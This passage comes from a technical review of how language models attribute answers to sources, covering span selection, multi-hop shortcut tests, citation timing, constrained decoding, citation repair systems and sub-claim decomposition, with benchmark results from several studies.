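where C_(i+1) is the next group of spans. The spans in that group become the sentence's citations. From "head coach of the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks" and "born on April 20, 1945," for example, the model could write a single sentence about Spurrier that cites both spans. GopherCite had already quoted exact text, but for the answer as a whole and not for each sentence.

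A chain-of-thought variant combines the last two steps. After selecting the spans, the model groups them, drafts the sentences and polishes the text in one go. Slobodkin and colleagues tested both versions by prompting Gemini Pro with a few worked examples. As a baseline, they prompted the same model to write its text and citations together, citing whole documents. The tests covered 45 questions that need long answers and 65 summaries, each covering several news articles. The researchers used an entailment model to check whether each sentence followed from its citations, and human raters evaluated the baseline and the chain-of-thought variant.

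| | Whole documents cited | Three steps | Chain-of-thought variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long answers** | | | |
| Supported, by entailment model | 49.8% | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| Supported, by human raters | 87.6% | – | 94.4% |
| Cited tokens per sentence | 2,153 | 65 | 48 |
| Checking time | 59 s | – | 35 s |
| **Summaries** | | | |
| Supported, by entailment model | 88.7% | 79.5% | 72.8% |
| Supported, by human raters | 89.3% | – | 79.9% |
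| Cited tokens per sentence | 844 | 93 | 75 |
| Checking time | 47 s | – | 22 s |

With the chain-of-thought variant, support for long answers rose by almost 40 points when scored by the entailment model, but by only about 7 when rated by humans. The entailment model may have been less accurate on citations of more than 2,000 tokens. The baseline also left 26.9% of its sentences without any citation, and its human score of 87.6% probably doesn't count those as failures, since it would otherwise be lower. Choosing spans first improved support for long answers, but the human ratings are a better measure of how much.

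For summaries, support fell according to both the entailment model and the human raters. A short citation leaves out context that a whole document would provide. In one summary, the model wrote about Obama's campaign finances, but the cited span mentioned only "the president." The raters found 109 sentences that their spans didn't fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence as the span or in the next sentence. The model could see such details because the third step shows it the documents with the spans highlighted.

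The shorter citations cut checking time by 41% for long answers and 53% for summaries. This helps anyone who has to check many sentences, although the test was small and the raters' agreement about support was only fair (0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Readers of summaries would lose some of the saving whenever they had to open the document to find a missing detail. Selecting the spans and writing the text also took longer than the baseline, at about 10 seconds instead of 7 per long answer and about 50 seconds instead of 9 per summary. The raters scored the long answers as equally fluent but slightly less helpful, at 4.5 out of 5 instead of 4.7.

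Slobodkin and colleagues also tried the opposite order, in which Gemini wrote its text first and a separate procedure then searched the documents for evidence. This evidence supported 50.2% of sentences in long answers and 67.8% in summaries, as measured by the entailment model, fewer than in either version that selected spans first. The citations were also longer, at about 140 to 150 tokens. The result favors choosing the evidence first, although the procedures differ in more than their order.

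They also trained a much smaller model for each step, using constrained decoding to block any text that isn't in the documents, so that it had to copy spans word for word. Only 52.7% of its sentences in long answers and 64.4% in summaries were supported. A weak model can copy a quotation exactly and still write an inaccurate sentence about it.

### Naming facts without combining them

A model can name all the right facts without putting them together. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this disconnected reasoning in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*. Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One fact says that the Cold War started in 1947, and another says that India became independent that year. A model should use the year in one fact to find the other. But if only one sentence in the input mentions a country becoming independent, the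 model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started. It can separately pick out the only sentence about the Cold War, and both its answer and its evidence get full marks.

To detect this, Trivedi and colleagues give the model two versions of the input, each missing one of the two facts, so neither contains enough to answer the question properly. A program then takes the answer the model was more confident about and pools the facts the model named. If the combined result is correct, the model could have reached it without connecting the facts. For questions with more than two facts, the program tries every way of dividing them into two sets, and a correct result from any one division is enough.

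A question is a fair test only if the input contains plausible wrong answers. In the Gamecocks example, the version without P1 still includes the birth dates of Spurrier and Richt, and those passages alone give no good reason to choose 1945 over 1960. If P3 were also missing, 1945 would be the only birth year left, and the model could give it without identifying the coach.

On HotpotQA, XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9, but only 17.5 points of that required combining facts. A much simpler, older model earned about as many points from combining facts. On a score for both the answer and its supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the older model by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from combining facts better.

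Choosing supporting facts turned out to be just as easy to do without connecting them. When trained on the split inputs, XLNet identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7, although it never received both facts together. A high supporting-fact score on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that a model has connected the facts.

However, the test only shows what a model can do when a fact is missing, which may differ from what it does when both are present. It can also misjudge a model that already knows the missing fact. A model that learned about Spurrier's coaching career in training could read P2 alone, make the right connection and still be marked as using disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it must be much greater for current models, which know far more than XLNet did.

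### Attempts to make models combine facts

To address this problem, Trivedi and colleagues made the test harder. For each question, they added versions of the input with a fact missing, which the model had to recognize as insufficient. It got no credit unless it judged every version correctly. They then trained XLNet to do as well as it could without connecting facts. Its answer F1 was 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the harder test, so the change removed a large part of the problem but not all.

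Dataset builders have also tried to write questions that allow fewer shortcuts. MuSiQue chains single-fact questions together and filters the results strictly. *Omanic* (2026) has human reviewers try to answer each four-step question from its last part or from general knowledge, skipping the steps in between. Path-FiD and SeqGraph gained more on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, as one would expect if writing down the evidence helps most when shortcuts are scarce.

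Ramesh and colleagues changed the models instead. They used the split inputs from HotpotQA to measure how high an answer F1 each of their larger models could reach without connecting facts. It was 53.5 for the model that wrote only an answer, 48.8 for Path-FiD, which writes the evidence first, and 45.7 for SeqGraph, which also links the passages. Both changes reduced the models' ability to answer without connecting facts, but most of it remained.

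One example shows that a model can get the evidence right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. The question is which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964, and the answer is the Dewey Lake Monster, also known as the Michigan Bigfoot. The two required passages are about that monster and about Bigfoot. Path-FiD answered correctly but replaced the Bigfoot passage with one about Chessie, a sea monster from the 1970s and 1980s. SeqGraph named the right two passages but then gave the wrong answer, "Bigfoot."

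Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, tried to train existing models not to answer from only part of the evidence. During training, the model processes each question three times, once with one real paragraph and random text for the rest, once with that paragraph scrambled, and once with everything intact. The first two passes are supposed to account for what the model can work out from part of the evidence, so that it learns from the third what only the full set can provide.

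With BERT, an older language model, this lowered the F1 from 64.1 to 54.6 for naming supporting sentences without connecting them, while the ordinary score fell only from 83.8 to 82.8. XLNet's results hardly changed. A third model became more accurate, but more of its answer score also came from answering without connecting facts. A fourth improved on the split inputs but lost 2.4 points of answer F1 on the ordinary questions.

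Models that reason at length may be better at combining facts than any of these. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that when a question's facts are scattered among 18 documents, models perform only as well as they do with the fact in the least visible position. But "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did as well when irrelevant documents were included as with the relevant ones alone. This suggests they can find the facts among irrelevant documents, although a shortcut might work equally well in both conditions. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, still describes shortcuts as frequent and calls for tests that don't allow them. Models can also fail to combine facts they learned in training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that models can answer two questions separately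 yet fail on the question that joins them.

Disconnected reasoning matters less to a reader checking one answer than to a researcher measuring progress. If the answer cites P1 and P2, the reader can connect them himself. But a model that relies on shortcuts will look reliable until a search returns two plausible birth dates.

### From choosing evidence to relying on it

Choosing supporting facts first should make the model rely more on the evidence, mainly because the facts it has just copied can influence the answer. When the model adds a citation afterward, the sentence is already written and the citation can't change it.

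Developers can strengthen the effect by limiting what the model reads. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system in which a search component selects the evidence, and the answering model receives only that text and an instruction to use nothing else. The answering model therefore can't choose passages to suit an answer it already has, though it can still ignore the passages it receives. After the answer is complete, another component removes sources that don't directly support it, which reduced the average number of cited documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without affecting the quality of the answers.

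Jin and colleagues provide some evidence that copying facts makes models more likely to answer from the passage. They used passages altered to contradict well-known facts and counted how often a model answered from parametric memory instead. On single-fact questions, REFACT lowered this rate from 17.1% to 11.6% for the smaller model and from 20.8% to 13.1% for the larger. Training on long documents without copied evidence barely helped, at 16.7% and 19.0%. CARE, another method that brings evidence into the reasoning, reached 12.8% and 14.6%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on REFACT's particular rewards. On questions that need several facts, REFACT's models still gave the remembered answer 16.2% and 18.2% of the time.

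Choosing supporting facts first doesn't guarantee that the model relies on them, because post-rationalization is still possible. The model could have settled on 1945 before it picked out the first sentence of P2, even though the evidence is written before the answer. This is harder to notice than a citation added afterward, since the text reads as if the model drew the answer from the evidence.

The training examples for REFACT may encourage that appearance. People had already marked the supporting facts, and Gemini received them before it wrote its reasoning. Jin and colleagues then kept only the examples that reached the right answer. The smaller models therefore learned from reasoning that reads like a search for evidence, although Gemini had been given the evidence.

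Path-FiD's answers appeared in the supporting sentences it had named 90.3% of the time. Yavuz and colleagues considered this strong but still implicit evidence of how the model had reached its answers. A model that picked its sentences to match an answer from memory could produce the same overlap.

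## When and how the citation is written

A model can attach citations while it writes each sentence or after it has finished the answer. A further step can check the citations and repair the bad ones. For the Gamecocks question, the three methods could look like this:

Citations can be written with the answer, added afterward, or corrected after a check. In the first case, the answer is written as "Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks (P1). He was born in 1945 (P2)." In the second, the same two sentences are drafted without citations, and a second pass adds P1 to the first and P2 to the second. In the third, the draft cites P1 for Spurrier's birth year, but a check shows that only P2 gives it, so the citation is changed to P2.

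The finished sentences can be identical whether the citations are written with the answer or added afterward, so a reader can't tell which method produced them. Citing afterward works with text from any model, and the second pass can search for evidence one sentence at a time. But it takes an extra step, and the citations come too late to influence the answer. A repair step can change the citation marker, the sentence or both.

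### Citing during or after writing

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. All but one of the methods used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. ALCE contains general questions with short documents, and LongBench-Cite contains general questions with long ones. REASONS asks which papers a scientific sentence should cite, and FEVER consists of short claims to verify. The table shows the results for methods with a retrieval step. Coverage is the share of the dataset's correct citations that appear in the answer. Correctness combines precision and recall, measured against the same citations, as F1 does.

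| Dataset | Coverage, during | Coverage, after | Correctness, during | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34.0% | 62.0% | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 57.7% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| REASONS | 80.2% | 81.4% | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| FEVER | 70.2% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 67.1% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage on every dataset, while citing during writing gave higher correctness on three of the four. More elaborate methods showed a sharper trade-off on FEVER, where citing during writing reached 93.7% correctness but only 27.2% coverage, and citing afterward reached 76.6% correctness and 74.4% coverage. On ALCE, however, the elaborate method that cited afterward did better on both measures.

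Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes uses, but their results support this only weakly. They define coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet on FEVER, a method with 27.2% coverage had 88.1% recall. On ALCE, citing afterward without retrieval scored 88.1% for correctness, more than twice the score of any method with retrieval, and they don't explain why. Slobodkin and colleagues had found fewer supported sentences when the search for evidence came last, but they compared this with selecting spans first, not with citing during writing.

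Human raters also preferred citing afterward. They judged that the sources backed every claim in 78% of those answers, compared with 69% when the model cited as it wrote. But they found citations that were invented or came from outside the dataset in 37% and 41% of answers, respectively. Retrieval mattered more than timing in several tests. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised correctness from 27.2% to 76.9% when the model cited as it wrote.

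### Instructions, schemas and constrained decoding

A program can only check citations it can find, so developers want the model to write them in a fixed form. The simplest way is to describe the form in the prompt and show an example. Saxena and colleagues told the model to put a numbered tag after every factual claim, then showed it a cited answer about who first recorded "The Sound of Silence." A prompt can't guarantee the form, however, and the model may still leave out a tag or invent a number.

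A schema is a stricter method. It lists the named fields that the output must contain and the type of data in each. LangChain's *How to get a RAG application to add citations*, a guide from a company that makes software for building applications with language models, gives a schema that would produce something like this:

> **answer:** Steve Spurrier, who coached the 2007 Gamecocks, was born in 1945.
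>
> **citations:**
>
> source_id: 1, quote: "Steve Spurrier was head coach of the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks"
>
> source_id: 2, quote: "Steve Spurrier was born on April 20, 1945"

The order of the fields matters because this schema makes the model commit to 1945 before it cites any evidence. Putting the citations first is a trivial change that should bring some of the benefit of choosing supporting facts before the answer. The order probably matters less for a model that reasons at length before filling in the fields, since it may already have found its evidence.

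A schema can guarantee that there is a quote field, but not that the text in it is a real quotation. LangChain's schema specifies a "VERBATIM" quote, yet in the guide's cheetah example, the model ends the quotation with a period where the source has a comma and continues. That error is harmless, but a wrong digit in a birth year would also fit the schema.

Constrained decoding can prevent copying errors. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. A program sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, and the model chooses from the rest. To decide which tokens to forbid, the program uses a finite-state machine, which keeps track of which part of the format the model is writing. For a sentence about Spurrier's birth, it could have three states:

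1. **Claim.** The model can write any words, or the symbol that opens a citation.
2. **Document.** The model can write only P1, P2 or P3.
3. **Quotation.** The model can write only text that appears in the chosen passage. If it has chosen P2 and copied "Steve Spurrier was born on," the only word that can come next is "April."

The result is an exact copy, but the model can still choose the wrong passage or sentence. If it chooses P1 in the second state, it can no longer quote the birth date, because P1 doesn't contain one. It then has to quote something irrelevant or start again.

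### FullCite and near-verbatim quotations

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods with FullCite, a system that follows each claim with a document number and a quotation. One variant relies on instructions alone. Another uses constrained decoding and restarts the answer with more randomness, up to three times, when the model departs from the format or the source. A single word can trigger a restart, as when the model wrote "responsive" where the document has "responsible."

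The remaining variant lets the model finish, then matches each inexact quotation to the most similar text in the document it named. Similarity is the number of different words the two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The program accepts a match if the similarity is at least 0.7. Suppose the model copies the first sentence of P2 but leaves out "Beach." The original has 12 different words and the copy has 11 of them, so the similarity is 11/12, or 0.92, and the program restores the original. If the model writes 1954 instead of 1945, the similarity is 11/13, or 0.85, and the program also corrects the quotation. But it doesn't correct the claim before the quotation. If the claim also says 1954, the corrected quotation contradicts it, which makes the error easy to see.

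Yeginbergen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ExpertQA contains questions from 32 fields. The table gives the F1 of the quoted spans, measured against the spans marked as evidence for each question.

| Model | Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
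| Qwen3 | Instructions only | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 | Constrained decoding | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 | Matched afterward | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 | Instructions only | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 3 | Constrained decoding | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 | Matched afterward | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Matching raised Qwen3's score on ASQA from 12.8 to 61.9, but Gemma 3 did worse on BioASQ with either strict method than with instructions alone. Qwen3 also chose documents less accurately on BioASQ, where its document F1 fell from 58.1 to 49.3.

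The large gain on ASQA can't come from matching alone. Qwen3's document F1 rose there too, from 33.9 to 81.0, although the matching step only searches the document the model has already named. Much of the improvement probably comes from this variant also retrying when a citation is invalid and refusing to answer if the retries fail.

A simpler method scored even higher on ASQA, at 75.1. It wrote the whole answer without citations, then searched the documents for the sentences most similar to it. It also scored 32.7 on ExpertQA, higher than any FullCite variant, but only 16.8 on BioASQ. However, these scores measure whether a system found the evidence for the question, not whether that evidence supports what the model wrote. ReClaim, an earlier constrained system that trains separate models to write claims and to copy evidence, scored 44.0 on BioASQ when built on Qwen3 but only 10.3 when built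 on Gemma 3.

None of the FullCite variants corrected the models' tendency to cite documents near the top of the input. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, so an even spread would give the first two 40% of the citations. They received 81.8% with instructions alone and 83.9% with constrained decoding. Unless BioASQ lists its best documents first, the models were probably missing evidence further down.

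### The cost of a strict format

Stricter formats also made FullCite refuse more often. On ASQA, it refused 0.2% of questions with instructions only, 41.7% with matching and 56.6% with constrained decoding. The researchers had already removed about 350 questions whose documents didn't state the answer explicitly, but some of the remaining documents were hard to quote from. Refusing may be better than citing bad evidence, but users won't find a system very useful if it refuses half of their questions.

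The answers themselves got worse on some kinds of questions and better on others. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, answer F1 fell from 81.8 with instructions only to 69.5 with matching and 63.9 with constrained decoding. The corresponding scores on ExpertQA were 60.7, 48.4 and 38.5. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the high scores for instructions only because that version often left out the citations. But a missing citation doesn't change whether a yes-or-no answer is correct, so the drop looks like a real loss of accuracy. Refusals can't explain all of the drop on BioASQ, where they made up 5% or less.

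On BioASQ questions that ask for a fact, however, the score rose from 42.2 with instructions alone to 52.6 with matching and 52.3 with constrained decoding. This score measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer, so answers that stayed closer to the documents may have scored higher even when the facts were the same. The researchers also tested answers without citations, but these aren't a good baseline because they scored only 38.6 on BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, about what a model could get by giving the same answer every time.

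Training a model to write citation markers can also make its answers worse. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, found that Llama 3 answered less accurately when trained on cited answers than when trained on the same data without the citations. They suggest that the markers disrupt the patterns a model learned from ordinary text. To a model, the "2" in a marker is just a number with no particular connection to the second document.

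Their system, C2-Cite, builds that connection into the marker. A model represents every token as a vector. C2-Cite gives the marker for document i the average of the vectors of that document's tokens:

c_i = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N) / N

At each step, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a word or a marker. If a marker, the system compares the model's current state with every c_i and favors the most similar document. The marker for P2 would therefore carry some information about Spurrier's birth and would remain in the model's input for the next sentence.

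On three datasets from ALCE, the best version of C2-Cite averaged a citation F1 of 53.2, compared with 50.3 for Front, the best earlier system in the comparison. Average answer correctness was 24.3, compared with 20.7. Replacing the document averages with ordinary marker vectors lowered C2-Cite's citation F1 on ASQA from 75.3 to 48.8 and its correctness from 48.8 to 40.9.

But C2-Cite didn't remove the conflict on QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers. Plain prompting found 18.6% of the answers with a citation F1 of 14.3, while C2-Cite found 13.8% with a citation F1 of 29.6. Selecting spans first, as Slobodkin and colleagues did, had an average citation F1 of 23.6 in these tests, compared with 35.3 for plain prompting. The advantage of selecting spans first with Gemini Pro evidently doesn't carry over to every model.

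All of these experiments used models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A larger model may follow a strict format with less effect on its answers, but the results are a good reason to measure accuracy again after changing the citation format.

### Citation features from AI companies

Some AI companies now copy the cited text for developers. Anthropic's *Citations*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a feature that first splits each document into sentences. Claude writes its answer with pointers to these sentences in an internal format. A program then looks up each pointer and copies the text from the document into the response. For Spurrier's birth, the feature would return the first sentence of P2 and its position, characters 0 to 68.

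The quotation has to exist in the source because the model never writes it. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* says that citations are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the documents provided. It also reports that the feature was much more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant quotations, but gives no figures. Simon Willison, a software developer, credits the underlying idea to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting. Willison notes that building such a system from scratch took complicated prompts and code.

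Valid pointers don't guarantee a citation for every claim. Anthropic warns that if a prompt asks for only JSON, the response may contain few or no citations. It advises developers who need structured data to ask for one plain line per field and check that each field has a value and a citation, since the feature guarantees neither.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a separate feature that uses constrained decoding to guarantee that a response matches a schema. In May 2026, a request that combined this feature with citations returned an error, because citations have to appear between pieces of text and a strict schema doesn't allow that.

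A quotation can be genuine and still fail to support the claim. If Claude wrote that Spurrier was born in 1960 and pointed to the first sentence of P3, the program would return an exact quotation about Mark Richt. The answer would be wrong even though every guarantee held.

### Repairing citations

To catch that error, a system has to compare the claim with the passage. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, developed an early system that does this for text from any model and corrects what it finds. If a draft gave Spurrier's birth year as 1960, RARR would work through these steps:

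1. Write questions about the draft, such as "When was Steve Spurrier born?"
2. Search the web with each question and keep the most relevant excerpt, up to four sentences long.
3. Compare the answer in the draft (1960) with the answer in the excerpt (1945).
4. If they disagree, change the draft and leave as much of it alone as possible.

RARR then attaches up to five excerpts as evidence. In tests on text from the PaLM and LaMDA models, human raters found that the share of fully supported sentences rose from 35.4% to 43.4% for answers to factual questions, from 24.5% to 31.5% for chains of reasoning, and from 13.2% to 28.3% for conversation. RARR preserved the text's intended meaning in at least 90% of cases. Another editing system, EFEC, reached 48.3% support on the factual answers but preserved the intended meaning in only 16% of cases, often because it cut several sentences down to one.

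Searching with neutral questions helps RARR avoid evidence that only repeats the draft. One draft said California produces the most peaches. A search using that sentence found an article with the same claim, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. Any system that cites after writing faces the same risk if it searches only for text resembling its own answer.

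RARR's edits can leave an answer inconsistent. In one draft, Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand. It also tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, and some of these are false.

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead removes unsupported statements before the model writes its final answer. The model first drafts a cited answer from five passages, and an entailment model discards every statement that doesn't follow from its citations. For example, the entailment model would discard "Steve Spurrier was born in 1960 (P3)". The answering model then reads each passage separately and, if it finds the passage useful, answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these statements too, and a program adds the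 passage number to each one that is supported. Finally, the answering model combines the surviving statements into one answer and reuses their citation markers.

Across four datasets, VeriCite raised average citation F1 for all five models that Qian and colleagues tested. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, citation F1 rose from 48.2 with ordinary prompting to 59.0, while answer correctness rose only from 27.0 to 27.7. With Llama 3 on ASQA, switching off the entailment checks lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but left correctness at 41.6.

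These gains may be somewhat inflated, because VeriCite filters its statements with TRUE, the same entailment model that ALCE uses to score citations. But when Qian and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the checker on 200 questions, citation F1 was 79.2, compared with 80.1 for TRUE. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using the same model to filter statements and score citations.

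Reading passages separately is a weakness for multi-hop questions. P2 includes when Spurrier was born but not that he coached the Gamecocks, so a model given only P2 may classify it as useless. Qian and colleagues suspect this is why VeriCite did not improve three of the models' correctness on multi-hop questions.

A repair step can also change only the citation marker and leave the sentence alone. The guard in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) works this way. It uses a 3-billion-parameter model to check whether the cited passage supports the claim. If an answer reads "He was born in 1945 (P1)" and P1 fails the check, the guard ranks the other passages by the words they share with the claim and checks the best match. If that passage, say P2, supports the claim, the guard moves the citation there. Otherwise, it marks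 the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

Goo and colleagues tested the ranking on questions about research papers for which people had marked the supporting passages. It put a correct passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for random choice. But a passage that contradicts a claim often shares as many words with it as one that supports it, so the second check is essential. A moved citation shows readers where to find evidence for the claim, not where the model got it.

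The guard has to decide how low a support score should be before it flags a citation. Goo and colleagues set this threshold using n citations that are known to be unsupported. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of bad citations they are willing to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 known bad citations and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the guard flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If future bad citations resemble the 99, each has at least a 90% chance of being caught.

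That condition is hard to meet. Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on unrelated passages from the same papers, which are easy to reject. A threshold set this way caught 90% of them but only 37% of the unsupported claims in a harder dataset. Calibrating on more realistic errors restores the guarantee but also makes the guard flag more good citations. When they ran the guard on answers from actual systems, most claims that deserved a flag had no support in any passage provided, so moving the citation to another passage would not have helped.

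## Splitting an answer into sub-claims

A repair step compares a claim with a passage, but one sentence can contain several claims. Suppose an answer reads "Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks and was born in 1960 (P1, P2)." P1 supports the first claim, and P2 contradicts the second. If a checker must give the whole sentence one verdict, marking it "supported" leaves the wrong year in place, and marking it "unsupported" rejects a correct fact. "Partly supported" is accurate but doesn't identify which part is wrong.

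A checker can also miss an unsupported part of a claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The claim is that a gene variant has three effects on lab-grown neurons, the third being that it causes some of them to degenerate. The evidence supports the first two effects but not the third. An entailment model accepted the whole claim, but rejected the third part when it judged each part separately.

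The remedy is to split the answer into sub-claims and check each one. For the running example, the result is short:

> **Sub-claim 1** (P1): Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks.
>
> **Sub-claim 2** (P2): Steve Spurrier was born in 1945.

P1 has to connect Spurrier to the team and the season, and P2 has to give his birth year. The sub-claims resemble the plan's sub-questions, but they come from the finished answer, so they include anything the model added that was not in the plan.

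### Cutting, restoring and carrying over

A program, usually a prompted language model, splits a sentence of the answer into sub-claims, adds any context each one needs from the surrounding text, and attaches the sentence's citations to them.

A useful rule from the prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) is to split a conjunction when its parts could get different verdicts. "Born in 1945 in Miami Beach" should become two sub-claims, because a passage could confirm the year and not the place. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) allows a split only between parallel facts and only if the meaning stays the same. Removing "2007" from the Spurrier sub-claim would leave "Steve Spurrier coached the South Carolina Gamecocks," which a passage about the 2010 season would also support.

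The second step is called decontextualization. "He was born in 1945" could be about anyone, so the splitter replaces "He" with "Steve Spurrier." If the answer also mentions Mark Richt, the splitter could choose his name by mistake, and the checker would then reject a correct statement. When the text doesn't contain the missing information, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model reply "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing.

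Citations are easy to carry over when a sentence has only one. If the answer reads "Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 Gamecocks and was born in 1945 (P1, P2)," the splitter could assign P1 to the first sub-claim and P2 to the second, but it would have to determine which passage supports which sub-claim. Alternatively, it could copy both citations to both sub-claims and leave that matching to the checker.

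Splitters make relatively few mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, reports a hand check of 120 text segments and their sub-claims that found problems in eleven. In five, the meaning had shifted slightly, and most of the other six were not fully split or had an unresolved reference such as a pronoun. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

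### FActScore and the test of the separate steps

The method became standard with Min et al. (2023), in *FActScore*, although researchers had split text into small units of meaning for years before that. An atomic fact, in their terms, is a short statement containing one piece of information. The score of a text y is

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source C supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

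A model's score is the average over the prompts it responds to. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies. Min et al. also built an automatic version with an error below 2% and used it to score 6,500 texts from 13 models. Having human judges score those texts would have cost $26,000.

The source C was a body of reference text such as Wikipedia, and the biographies didn't need citations. To score a cited answer, a checker instead compares each sub-claim with the passages cited for it. The formula also rewards saying little, since a model that writes only two safe facts gets 100%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the formula: support is never debatable, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The last assumption is doubtful for passages from a web search.

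Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, tested each step of splitting separately. Their answers were about videos, and each citation pointed to a stretch of picture or sound. People wrote reference sub-claims for 635 sentences, and Gemini models then split the same sentences. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which did best. "Match" is an F1 score for similarity to the reference sub-claims, and "citations" is the share of sub-claims that kept exactly the citations of their original sentence.

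| Method | Match, one sentence at a time | Citations | Match, whole answer at once | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decontextualize, then cut | 81.8 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| Cut without decontextualizing | 79.8 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
| Both in a single step | 78.8 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 82.7 |

When all three Gemini models split an answer sentence by sentence, they scored 2.0 to 2.4 points lower without decontextualization and 3.0 to 3.7 points lower when they did everything in one step. The differences were smaller when the models split a whole answer at once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with the single step.

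The F1 score counts shared words, so a score of 81.8 doesn't mean that 81.8% of the sub-claims were right. "He was born in 1945" shares four words with "Steve Spurrier was born in 1945," which gives an F1 of 8/11, or 0.73, even though the sub-claim can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. A good sub-claim in different words could score lower. The two-point drop may therefore understate how much decontextualization matters.

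Wan and colleagues copy all of a sentence's citations to every sub-claim, so the citation figure measures only whether the citations were copied accurately, not whether each passage was matched to the right sub-claim. Copying also lowers their precision score, the share of citations that support the sub-claim they are attached to. For the sentence that cites both P1 and P2, copying produces four pairs of sub-claim and passage, only two of which are right, so the sentence would score 50% even if its original citations were flawless.

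Their full scoring method correlated with human scores at 0.86, compared with 0.58 for a model that judged each sentence's citations without splitting the sentence. But much of the advantage came from recognizing which sentences needed a citation and had one, which doesn't require splitting. The correlation on whether the citations were sufficient was 0.59 with splitting and 0.50 without.

### Hard cases

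Some cited statements are too short to be claims, so they can't be checked against a passage on their own. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer that calls the emperor penguin the "tallest" or biggest penguin in the world, with a citation directly after "tallest." The splitter has to use the rest of the sentence to rebuild the full claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

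Other statements only repeat the question. Asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, a model replied that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It put two citations on "novel" and three on the title, but none on "three months," the actual answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that many such citations can heavily skew an average. A checker could leave out sub-claims that restate the question, but this would be a mistake if the question contained an error. For example, if a user asked about the coach who won the 2007 national title with the Gamecocks, an answer that repeated the description would make a false claim, since P1 gives the team's record as six wins and six losses.

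The splitter needs a rule for whether a hedge is part of the claim. *EvoTrustRAG*'s rules remove hedges, so "Spurrier was probably born in 1945" becomes "Spurrier was born in 1945." That does no harm here, because P2 supports the stronger version. But if the source said only that he was probably born in 1945, removing the hedge would turn a supported statement into an unsupported one. The same rules leave out a remark that the evidence is insufficient, unless it also asserts a fact. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* has the splitter skip paragraphs that contain only vague or speculative language, so these paragraphs go unchecked.

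A negative claim must keep its "not," or the checker will test the opposite. Passages seldom state what didn't happen. P2 supports "Spurrier was not born in 1960" indirectly, by giving a different birth year. No passage supports "Spurrier never coached Georgia." The lack of any mention that he did isn't evidence that he didn't, so the right verdict is "not enough information."

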